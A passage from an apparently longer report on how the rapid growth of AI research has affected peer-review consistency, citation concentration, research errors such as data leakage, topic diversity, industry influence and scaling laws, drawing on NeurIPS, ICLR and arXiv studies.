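Many of the disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated such cases as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. The researchers also showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Yet for 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

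The two committees agreed least on which papers to highlight. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with only 3 in common.

The 2021 result may be distorted because, for 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers of the copy with the higher average score, which could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. The 2014 experiment was much smaller, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept somewhere between about 38% and 62% of accepted papers.

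### What the disagreement implies about quality

Cortes and Lawrence distinguish consistency from correctness. For example, two committees that both chose the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be preferable, because a consistent bias would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

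Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to see whether the reviewers had chosen well. Among the 414 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clear, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising good ones. Part of the difference between the two correlations may be statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes a correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure a paper's influence rather than its soundness.

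They traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. In their model,

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + that reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The three parts have estimated variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, personal opinion accounts for 1.27 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores.

The true share due to opinion is probably higher. Averaging three reviewers would cut the variance due to opinion to about 0.42, so the average scores of two committees should correlate at 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 0.42), or about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and move towards each other, which inflates the model's estimate of the variance due to quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) identifies this problem in a similar model of ICLR reviews.

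Even when review is noisy, better papers are more likely to be accepted. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated today's process with noise set to match the two NeurIPS experiments. In their model, a paper in the top 0.5% gets in 98% of the time, one ranked between the top 3% and 10% gets in 74% of the time, and one from the bottom half gets in 5% of the time. Because the bottom half is so large, it still supplies about a tenth of accepted papers. Increasing the number of reviews from three to eight would raise the 74% to 90%, but would take nearly three times as many reviewer hours. "Quality" in this model means whatever reviewers agree on, so a prejudice they all share counts as good judgement.

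### Review quality as submissions kept rising

Researchers often complain that growth has made NeurIPS decisions more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested this by comparing experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. They found no evidence of an increase, although the small 2014 sample could have hidden a moderate change. Nobody has repeated the experiment since, and submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues.

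Huang tried to fill the gap with public reviews of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then simulated two new committees for each paper. The committees would disagree on an estimated 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. If every simulated committee has two reviewers, disagreement rises by 0.62 percentage points a year, but most of that rise disappears when withdrawn papers are included. Those grew from none of the 2017 records to a quarter of those for 2025.

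The method performed only moderately well when Huang tested it against the NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement among papers that received a decision, but the actual figure was 26.6%. A version with reviewers about twice as noisy also fitted the experiment's result, so the method could miss a decline in reliability.

Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for using AI to assist reviewers, and point to signs that peer review is under strain. They report that reviewers' scores for the same ICLR paper spread further apart as submissions rose between 2019 and 2024. However, ICLR changed its scoring scale in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and wider gaps between the available scores can alone increase the spread. They also find that most ICLR reviewers never replied to authors during the discussion period. Reviewers were already silent in 2019, so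 the latest surge in submissions cannot be the only cause.

The clearest decline is in reviewers' confidence in their own judgement. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examined 73,089 reviews from 45 venues between 2017 and 2025. Average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened because large numbers of newcomers have joined the reviewer pool, AI methods now appear in papers outside reviewers' expertise, and organisers struggle to match papers to experts. They did not measure how much each factor contributed, and confidence also fell at venues outside AI.

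Lu and colleagues say that acceptance increasingly resembles a coin flip, but they measured reviewers' confidence, not the consistency of decisions. Reviewers who do not understand a paper well can still agree about it, for instance by checking whether it reports a higher benchmark score. Low confidence may also reflect unclear writing. In 2014, two separate committees tended to be unsure about the same papers, and Cortes and Lawrence think the papers' clarity was the reason.

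### Why very large fields may entrench famous papers

Even if reviewers choose well, readers may not notice a new idea. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that publishing a very large number of papers helps already famous papers stay on top. They analysed 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014 in the Web of Science, a citation index that sorts papers into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of new papers with how citations were distributed.

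Their measures include the share of citations going to the most-cited papers, how much the ranking of the top 50 changes from year to year, and how quickly new papers reach the top. They also measured disruption, which is positive if later papers tend to cite a work without also citing the earlier works it built on.

| Measure | Smaller field | Larger field |
|---|---|---|
| Citations going to the top 1% of papers (electrical engineering) | 8.6% at 10,000 papers a year | 16.7% at 100,000 |
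| Citations going to the bottom half (electrical engineering) | 43.7% at 10,000 | just over 20% at 100,000 |
| Correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next | 0.25 at 1,000 | 0.74 at 100,000 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years at 1,000 | under 1 year at 100,000 |
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% at 1,000 | 13% at 100,000 |

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to well-known ones, so authors have a reason to present their work as an extension of something famous. And when many ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention before any can spread. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. If the grains fall slowly, one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with each other. In a large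 field, a new paper can then reach the top only by attracting wide attention immediately, which would explain why the successful ones rise so quickly.

Fields usually grow as they age, so age could explain some of these patterns. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself, controlling for the passage of time. In this analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation between successive top-50 rankings by 0.09. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add about 0.18, much less than the difference of 0.49 in the table. Most of the gap between small and large fields therefore seems to have causes other than size.

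The supplement also tests whether newcomers are responsible, since they might cite famous papers because they know little else. In electrical engineering, experienced researchers changed their habits too. The same authors became about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-1% paper when the field grew tenfold, and the field's size when they wrote a paper mattered far more than its size when they joined.

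### Whether AI fits the pattern

AI is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's article, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), yet deep learning displaced the leading methods in computer vision within a few years of 2012. A blog post about the article treats deep learning as an exception because individual researchers and small laboratories could easily check that it worked. Everyone who followed the ImageNet contest saw AlexNet's winning margin at once, so news of it did not have to spread from one reader to the next.

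But AlexNet is a weak test of what happens in a crowded field, because the field was still small in 2012. The Transformer, a network design that compares all parts of an input with each other at once, appeared in 2017, when NeurIPS attendance was nearly five times its 2012 level. It also spread quickly and now underlies most language models, but it replaced earlier kinds of neural network within deep learning. The field has since grown several times over, and no rival has displaced deep learning.

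AI papers have come to cite newer work, which seems to contradict the idea of a frozen canon. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) covers about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. The average age of a cited work fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.2 years in language processing. In four other areas of computer science, it fell by only 4% on average. Nguyen and Eger conclude that knowledge goes out of date faster in AI.

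Growth could produce much of this fall without any change in how people choose what to cite. Suppose a field has long grown at a steady yearly rate g and authors cite earlier papers at random. The average cited paper is then about 1 ÷ ln(1 + g) years old, which is about 20 years at 5% growth and less than 5 at 24%, the recent growth rate of computer science papers on arXiv. Citing mostly recent papers is also compatible with entrenchment, since everyone may be citing the same few.

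Lu and colleagues, whose senior author is the same James Evans, find signs that this has happened. They measured citation inequality across computer science with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few receive nearly all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 in 2017 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. The rise began after the Transformer rather than after AlexNet, although the citation data before 2012 are sparse.

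*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that highly cited AI papers have also gathered citations faster since 2015. Before then, the most-cited fifth of papers took an average of about 1,000 days to reach 100 citations. The change fits Chu and Evans's prediction of sudden success, but a field with more papers also produces more citations, which makes a fixed target of 100 easier to reach.

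Chu and Evans's theory describes AI after 2017 better than AI in 2012. When the field was small and entry was cheap, a benchmark quickly showed that an unfashionable method worked. Benchmarks give less help to an idea that needs years of improvement before it beats the leading method, and Chu and Evans fear that large fields will lose such ideas.

### Ideas that suit the hardware

A method also has to run well on the machines that researchers own. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, for which researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. The processors of the time were too slow for large networks, and the leading AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited symbolic methods. Large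 networks became practical only with GPUs, which companies had developed for video games.

Hooker warns that the lottery is becoming harder to escape because companies now design chips for today's neural networks. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, relied on operations that ran poorly on such chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the Transformer. If manufacturers optimise their chips for it, researchers may neglect alternatives that might prove better, such as text diffusion, because they lack efficient hardware.

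Hooker acknowledges that the argument is hard to test, since nobody can observe how a neglected idea would have done on hardware built for it. The word "lottery" also understates the role of choice. Krizhevsky wrote special software to run AlexNet on GPUs, and "Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer's suitability for parallel computing as an advantage.

The growth of the field probably reinforces the effect. Newcomers who depend on shared software and rented GPUs can test an idea cheaply only if it runs well on both. As more people work on methods that suit current chips, manufacturers have more reason to design the next chips for those methods.

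### Four common faults in machine-learning papers

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), written for a debate at the 2018 ICML conference, describes four common faults in machine learning papers. The first is presenting speculation as explanation. For example, the inventors of batch normalisation, a popular technique for speeding up training, said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but they never defined the term precisely enough to test the claim. Later papers repeated the explanation as a known fact, though some research suggests it is wrong.

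The second fault is failing to identify what caused an improvement. Researchers often change several things at once and report a better score. To find out which change mattered, they would have to remove the changes one at a time and rerun the tests, a procedure called ablation. For example, Melis and colleagues re-examined several new designs for language models. When they tuned every design's settings, such as how fast it learns, with the same care, a standard network little changed since 1997 performed best, because the published gains had come from better tuning and not from the new designs.

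Lipton and Steinhardt call the third fault "mathiness", using mathematics to impress rather than to clarify. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method, included a theorem about a simpler kind of problem than the ones its users mostly care about. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam works well in practice, so it did not need the authority that the theorem added.

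The last is misleading language. "Reading comprehension", for example, became the name for scoring well on particular datasets. In one of these datasets, a program could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required several. A reader who took the name literally would have overestimated what the programs could do.

Lipton and Steinhardt thought these faults were becoming more common and suggested several causes, including the rapid growth of the community, the resulting shortage of reviewers, and the rewards for citations, attention and start-up companies. They presented this as speculation and did not count faults over time. Growth may have made such faults more common, but it did not create them, since AI researchers made similar complaints when the field was still small. In 1976, Drew McDermott criticised the field's lack of self-discipline.

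### Data leakage

Data leakage is an error that makes a model look better than it is. Researchers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, or when the model relies on information it would not have in real use. If a hospital has several scans of each patient and researchers split the scans at random, the same person may appear in both the training and test data. The model can then score well by recognising patients instead of disease.

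In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published a survey of data leakage in research that applies machine learning. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The errors ranged from training and testing on the same data to testing a model on people unlike those it was meant for.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one prominent study, many values in the data were missing, and the researchers used a program to estimate them from the values that were present. They filled the gaps in the training and test data together, so information from one set leaked into the other. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in this study and others, the complex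 models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

Leakage is relevant to the field's growth because many recent users of machine learning were trained in other disciplines. They can download a powerful model in minutes without learning how to test it properly, and reviewers at a medical or political science journal may not know what to look for either. The survey cannot show how common leakage is because it collected errors that other researchers had already found.

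### Code, checklists and training

In 2019 NeurIPS began to encourage authors to submit code and complete a checklist on reproducibility. The organisers' report, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, found that about three-quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from about half in 2018. Some of this increase might have happened anyway, because sharing code was already becoming more common. The figure does not measure how many results held up when others ran the code.

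Shared code makes errors easier to find. Kapoor and Narayanan could trace the mistakes in the civil-war studies because the political scientists had released their code and data. But someone must have time to do this checking, and it is impossible for most leading commercial models because their developers now keep the training code secret.

Since 2021 the NeurIPS checklist has covered transparency, research ethics and effects on society as well as reproducibility. It asks authors to disclose what they did rather than to follow a particular practice. On the checklist for their own experiment, for instance, Beygelzimer and colleagues answered "No" to the question of whether they had released their data, because the reviews were confidential. None of these studies compares the number of errors in similar papers with and without a checklist, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

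There is better evidence that conferences can train reviewers. At ICML 2020, Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues recruited researchers whom the conference would not normally have invited, selected them using a trial review, and guided them through the process. Senior committee members who oversaw both groups rated the newcomers' reviews more highly than those of the regular reviewers. The experiment was small and cannot separate the effects of selection and guidance, but it does show that newcomers can review well.

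In 2025, ICLR used a language model to suggest improvements to reviews. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which 26.6% of reviewers revised their reviews after receiving the suggestions, often making them more substantial, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Inexperience and incentives

Inexperience explains leakage better than it explains other faults. Leakage often comes from not knowing a technical rule, which people can learn. Incentives also contribute, because leakage makes results look better, and researchers have less reason to look for errors when a score is good.

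Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the four faults Lipton and Steinhardt describe. They deliberately took most of their examples from established researchers, including several from their own papers, to avoid harming students. The examples therefore cannot show whether students or established researchers make these mistakes more often, but they do show that experienced researchers make them too. Lipton recalls that when he was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague encouraged one of the faults by telling him to add more equations to a paper because reviewers would find it more convincing.

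Senior researchers also face strong pressure to publish. In *Position*, a critique of large AI conferences, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) divided the number of AI papers in a university ranking database by the number of AI professors. The result more than doubled in ten years, to over 4.5 papers per professor a year. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that average output per author stayed flat, because most authors are not professors, and a professor with more students can put their name on more papers. Professors with more papers have less time to check each one.

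The same pressure affects reviewing, which brings little reward. Cortes and Lawrence found that in 2014, reviewers who missed the deadline wrote shorter, more generous reviews and were less confident. Training would not give those reviewers more time. Cortes and Lawrence also note that universities and companies increasingly judge people by their papers at leading conferences. As more authors compete for places at these conferences, even a researcher who knows how to run a careful ablation may spend the time on another submission instead.

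Growth can therefore weaken standards by bringing in people with less training and by increasing competition among all researchers. No study has measured how much each contributes. One way to find out would be to compare the errors in papers written only by beginners with those in papers beginners wrote with experienced colleagues. Li and colleagues found that most newcomers to computer science start with an established co-author, who has a chance to catch their mistakes.

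## Whether more researchers widened the range of research, 2016 to 2026

Adding researchers could widen or narrow the range of AI research. A large community can spare people for unusual problems, and people with different backgrounds may notice different problems. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* cites a study in which women scientists produced more biomedical patents focused on women's health, and argues that a more diverse AI workforce could likewise take up neglected subjects, such as machine translation for communities that current systems serve badly.

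Newcomers to AI research download the same software, compete on the same benchmarks and apply to the same employers, which could draw them to the same topics. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reviews economic theory that predicts this. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would gain from continued work on an alternative. Someone who persists with an unfashionable method is worse off for it, while others get most of the benefit if the dominant method later runs into problems.

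### Measuring the range of topics

Klinger and colleagues break thematic diversity into three parts: how many topics there are, how evenly papers are spread over them, and how unlike the topics are. Shannon entropy, a common measure, covers the number of topics and the evenness. If pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If four topics have equal shares of the papers, each contributes −0.25 × ln 0.25 ≈ 0.35, and the entropy H is 1.39. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the other three have 10% each, the large topic contributes 0.25 and each small one 0.23, so H is 0.94. Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into an equivalent number of equally common topics, which is 4 for the even field and about 2.6 for the uneven one.

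Entropy treats two nearly identical topics in the same way as two very different ones. The Rao-Stirling index takes account of the difference by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance dᵢⱼ between them:

R = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Four equal topics score 0.75 if the distance between every pair is 1, but only 0.15 if it is 0.2. The economist Martin Weitzman devised a measure that uses only the distances, so it would not change if one topic grew from 25% to 70% of the field.

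In a growing field, a topic can lose share and still gain researchers. A topic with 25% of 1,000 papers has 250 papers, but if the field grows to 10,000 papers and the topic's share falls to 10%, it has 1,000. The entropy of the topic distribution may fall over the same period even though four times as many papers address the topic. Shares indicate where newcomers went, while the number of papers is a better guide to whether an unfashionable approach still has enough people to develop it.

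### Preprints up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million articles on arXiv up to August 2020. From these, they selected about 89,000 articles in four core AI categories, then added articles from other categories that used the vocabulary of AI unusually often. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics. The researchers discarded 193 of these, mostly collections of stock academic phrases, and recorded how much of each article belonged to each remaining topic. They calculated three diversity measures (evenness, Rao-Stirling and Weitzman), each in three versions.

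Evenness and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman's measure of diversity rose and levelled off earlier. Since 60% of the AI papers date from after 2018, most of the research appeared after diversity had stopped rising.

Klinger and colleagues redefined AI papers using citations, replaced the program that finds topics, and drew 1,000 papers from each year so that recent papers could not dominate. These three checks gave broadly the same result, although in some versions diversity declined at the end. The data therefore support the claim that AI research stopped widening better than they support the narrowing in the paper's title.

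The rise in diversity before 2017 is consistent with newcomers bringing new topics, but it may partly reflect the spread of arXiv. As researchers in more subfields began to post preprints, arXiv's AI papers would have become more varied even if the field had not. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, which draws on conferences and journals instead, finds that inequality between 150 AI topics fell until about 2012, then rose throughout the deep-learning boom until the data end in 2021. Neither dataset shows diversity rising after 2017.

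Klinger and colleagues assume that diversity is valuable, but admit that some of it may be useless, for instance if academics keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for better ones. A period of concentration can also be productive. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes research on the careers of artists, film directors and scientists, whose most successful periods typically began when they moved from exploring varied themes to focusing on a few. If a whole field concentrates, however, there is a risk that nobody will keep working on the alternatives.

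### Topics since the rise of language models

Data that end in 2020 or 2021 miss the boom in large language models, which learn to predict text by training on huge amounts of it. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used keywords to assign topics to 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The percentages below are shares of all papers at the five conferences in a given year, and one paper can count towards several topics.

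| Topic | Earlier year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 340 papers in 2022 (under 4%) | 3,720 (19%) |
| Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps | 128 in 2022 (1.5%) | 2,101 (11%) |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 138 in 2017 (5.6%) | 1,202 (6.1%) |

Reinforcement learning grew only as fast as the conferences, but that still added more than a thousand papers a year. At NeurIPS, older subjects such as optimisation also still had many papers, even as their shares fell. Newcomers to the conference mostly joined the dominant topics, but enough chose other subjects to keep those subjects active.

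Convergence went further at ACL, the main conference on language processing. The number of ACL papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, although the conference more than tripled in size between 2019 and 2025. Paper counts for several other traditional tasks, such as correcting grammar or working out which words refer to the same person, levelled off or fell. This may partly reflect a change in vocabulary, since a researcher who uses a large language model for translation may now choose "large language model" as a keyword.

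New topics also appeared within the dominant ones. Papers on reasoning rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, and papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, rose from 22 to 97. Alternatives to the Transformer remained rare. State space models, which need less computation to process long texts, were the subject of 42 papers in 2025, about 0.2% of the total.

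*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. Papers on large language models increased 2.4-fold, but seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision. The steepest declines were in five machine-learning topics, including classical inference, fairness theory and graph learning. Khanbayov and Kurban, by contrast, find steady growth in graph neural networks, so whether a subject shrank depends partly on how researchers define it.

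### Similar words and popular papers

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the full texts of papers instead of using topic labels. For each year from 2015 to 2025, they drew 100,000 random pairs of computer science papers from arXiv and measured how much the technical terms in each pair differed. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common.

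The average distance between two random papers is close to 1 because they share few terms. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, in nearly a straight line, while it barely changed in mathematics and physics. It fell by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterwards, so computer science papers were becoming more alike well before ChatGPT, and the trend slowed slightly after its release.

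The fall in average distance between papers that Bekkerman and colleagues found may not mean that AI research narrowed, because they cover all of computer science, in which AI's share has grown. If AI papers resemble each other more than they resemble papers on databases, the average distance would fall even if AI itself stayed as varied as before. For example, if AI grew from a quarter of papers to half, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4.

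Formatting may explain some of the rest. The conference name "Neural information processing systems" rose from the 107th most common term in 2015 to the 15th in 2025, probably because it appears in so many reference lists. When Bekkerman and colleagues filtered boilerplate out of biomedical papers, most of an apparent decline in diversity disappeared, but they did not apply the same filter to computer science. Even so, language models spread beyond AI conferences. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that these models changed the mix of topics at major conferences across computer science between 2019 and 2024.

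The most recent data suggest the opposite. In *Paper Espresso*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 13,388 papers that Hugging Face users recommended between May 2023 and April 2026. A language model gave each paper about three topic labels. The entropy of each month's topics stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. Between 19 and 408 new topics appeared each month, and Du and colleagues conclude that AI research is "broadening, not converging".

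Constant entropy would mean that the range of topics stayed the same. However, the monthly number of papers rose from 259 to a peak of 923, and larger samples pick up more rare topics, which raises measured entropy. The range could therefore have narrowed somewhat even if measured entropy stayed constant. The labels also include "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" as separate topics. When Du and colleagues merged such duplicates, five broad topics covered 56% of the papers. The sample includes only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that attracted attention on one website, whose users tend to favour unusual combinations of topics.

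*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* finds that the diversity of the disciplines linked to AI subfields by citation, measured as entropy, has changed little over time. By this measure, the many newcomers from medicine and engineering do not seem to have made AI more interdisciplinary, perhaps because most of them use AI rather than develop it.

### Computing power and the influence of companies

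Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tested whether the cost of computing had affected who could publish. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. To estimate what would have happened without the deep-learning boom, they used conferences on subjects it had barely touched, such as mobile computing. A statistical method combined these so that they tracked the AI conferences closely before 2012. The gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of the boom, per AI conference and year:

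| Authors' institution | Papers compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the shortfall in publications from lower-ranked universities to a "compute divide", since companies and rich universities could afford the equipment that deep learning needs. They also found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. But AlexNet's success in 2012 led to a hiring boom as well as demand for processors, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The shortfall is also measured against an estimate of what lower-ranked universities would otherwise have published, so they may have published more papers than before.

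The divide between companies and universities continued to widen in the most expensive research. According to Brookings, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model on 26% of 20 benchmarks in 2013 and 90% in 2022. In 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Canada's national computing service for academics was recently able to meet only a fifth of the demand for GPUs.

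Companies cover a narrower range of topics than other institutions, although having fewer kinds of institution does not necessarily mean fewer topics. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015 that had a company author with samples of 1,000 that did not. Company papers were less diverse on all nine versions of the diversity measures. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), which also used samples of equal size, reports the same difference in every area of AI it examined. Companies specialised in topics such as advertising, recommendation systems and GPU software, while academics did relatively more on medical imaging, epidemics, and law and ethics.

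The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations in 2018–2020, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was less diverse than that of other organisations in eight of nine versions of the comparison, but the gap was statistically significant in only two. Some prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, had among the least diverse research.

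Companies accounted for only about a tenth of participation in the arXiv papers, too little to narrow the field much by themselves. But their papers received about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for date, topic and the number of institutions. About 60% of the company papers also had a university co-author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), which covers ten leading conferences from 1998 to 2022, finds that papers with industry funding increasingly cite each other and cite papers without such funding less.

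This evidence does not prove that companies changed what others chose to study, because academics may cite company papers when both groups are responding to the same successful method. The share of the most-cited papers written by companies alone has since fallen, yet research became more concentrated on language models. If companies still influence what researchers study, they probably do so more through their models than through their papers.

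The compute divide may even preserve some variety, because a university group that cannot afford to train a leading model has a reason to choose a problem that needs less computing power. That would help explain why academic research remains more diverse, but it would also leave the most expensive questions to a few companies.

### Shared datasets and shared aims

If benchmarks draw newcomers to the same problems, research should concentrate on fewer datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. (Koch also co-wrote the history of AI "monoculture".) On most tasks, researchers concentrated on fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, and many of those datasets were borrowed from other tasks. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all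 uses. Language processing was a partial exception.

This is good evidence that the ways researchers test ideas have converged, but weaker evidence that the ideas themselves have, since two groups can try very different methods on the same photographs. Still, the small number of institutions gives a few groups a lot of influence over what counts as progress, however many people compete.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues looked for similarity in researchers' stated aims by reading 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers line by line. Half were from 2008 and 2009, and half from 2018 and 2019. Researchers most often justified their work by citing performance, generalisation to new data, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15 papers explained how the project related to a need in society, and one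 discussed possible harm.

Birhane and colleagues chose the papers for their influence, so the sample represents successful research better than it represents the whole community's work. It also predates the NeurIPS checklist's questions about effects on society. Within those limits, it suggests that a decade of growth had not widened the aims of the most influential papers. Newcomers with other aims may have joined the field but been cited less often.

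### Sciences that use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tension among scientists who use AI in their own disciplines. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged 22% less with each other's work.

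Hao and colleagues measured the range of research by comparing how widely the content of equal-sized samples of papers spread out. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data. The finding fits the prediction that shared tools make research more alike, and many recent newcomers to AI are scientists like those studied. However, the study did not measure the diversity of research among people who develop AI methods, and scientists who adopt AI may have already differed from their colleagues.

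Scientific papers have also narrowed for reasons other than AI. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) measures how far apart the topics within a single paper are. Between 2010–2014 and 2023–2025, that distance fell from 0.543 to 0.484 in engineering and from 0.413 to 0.372 in medicine. Larger teams explain part of the fall in some fields, perhaps because they divide problems into smaller pieces. These figures are consistent with the flat diversity that Bekkerman and colleagues found in mathematics and physics, because a discipline can still cover many topics even if each paper covers few.

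### Physicists and the scaling laws

Some newcomers changed AI's agenda. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) came from an OpenAI team that included several people trained in physics, among them Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University. Physicists often look for simple relationships that hold over a huge range of sizes, and the team looked for one between a language model's size and its error.

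They measured error by the "loss", which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss L followed a power law in N, the number of adjustable weights:

L(N) = (N꜀ ÷ N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076

N꜀ is a constant fitted to the data. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. Similar laws held for the amount of data and computing power. The shape of the network, such as how many layers it had, mattered very little within a wide range.

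The exponent is small, so improvement is expensive but predictable. A laboratory could train a series of small models, fit a line to the results and estimate how well a much larger one would perform before paying to train it. The finding also made new network designs look less valuable than adding weights, data and processors. In the same year, OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor.

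Outsiders deserve only part of the credit, because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already reported power laws in several areas of deep learning in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues extended the finding over a far larger range and used it to work out how to spend a fixed computing budget. Their advice was partly wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used.

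Like Hopfield in the 1980s, the physicists brought a new question and a new way to answer it. In that sense, their work supports the prediction that varied backgrounds widen research. But their answer gave everyone else a reason to pursue the same strategy, which only rich organisations could follow to its limit. A newcomer's idea can therefore add variety to a field at first but reduce it once the idea succeeds.

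### African languages

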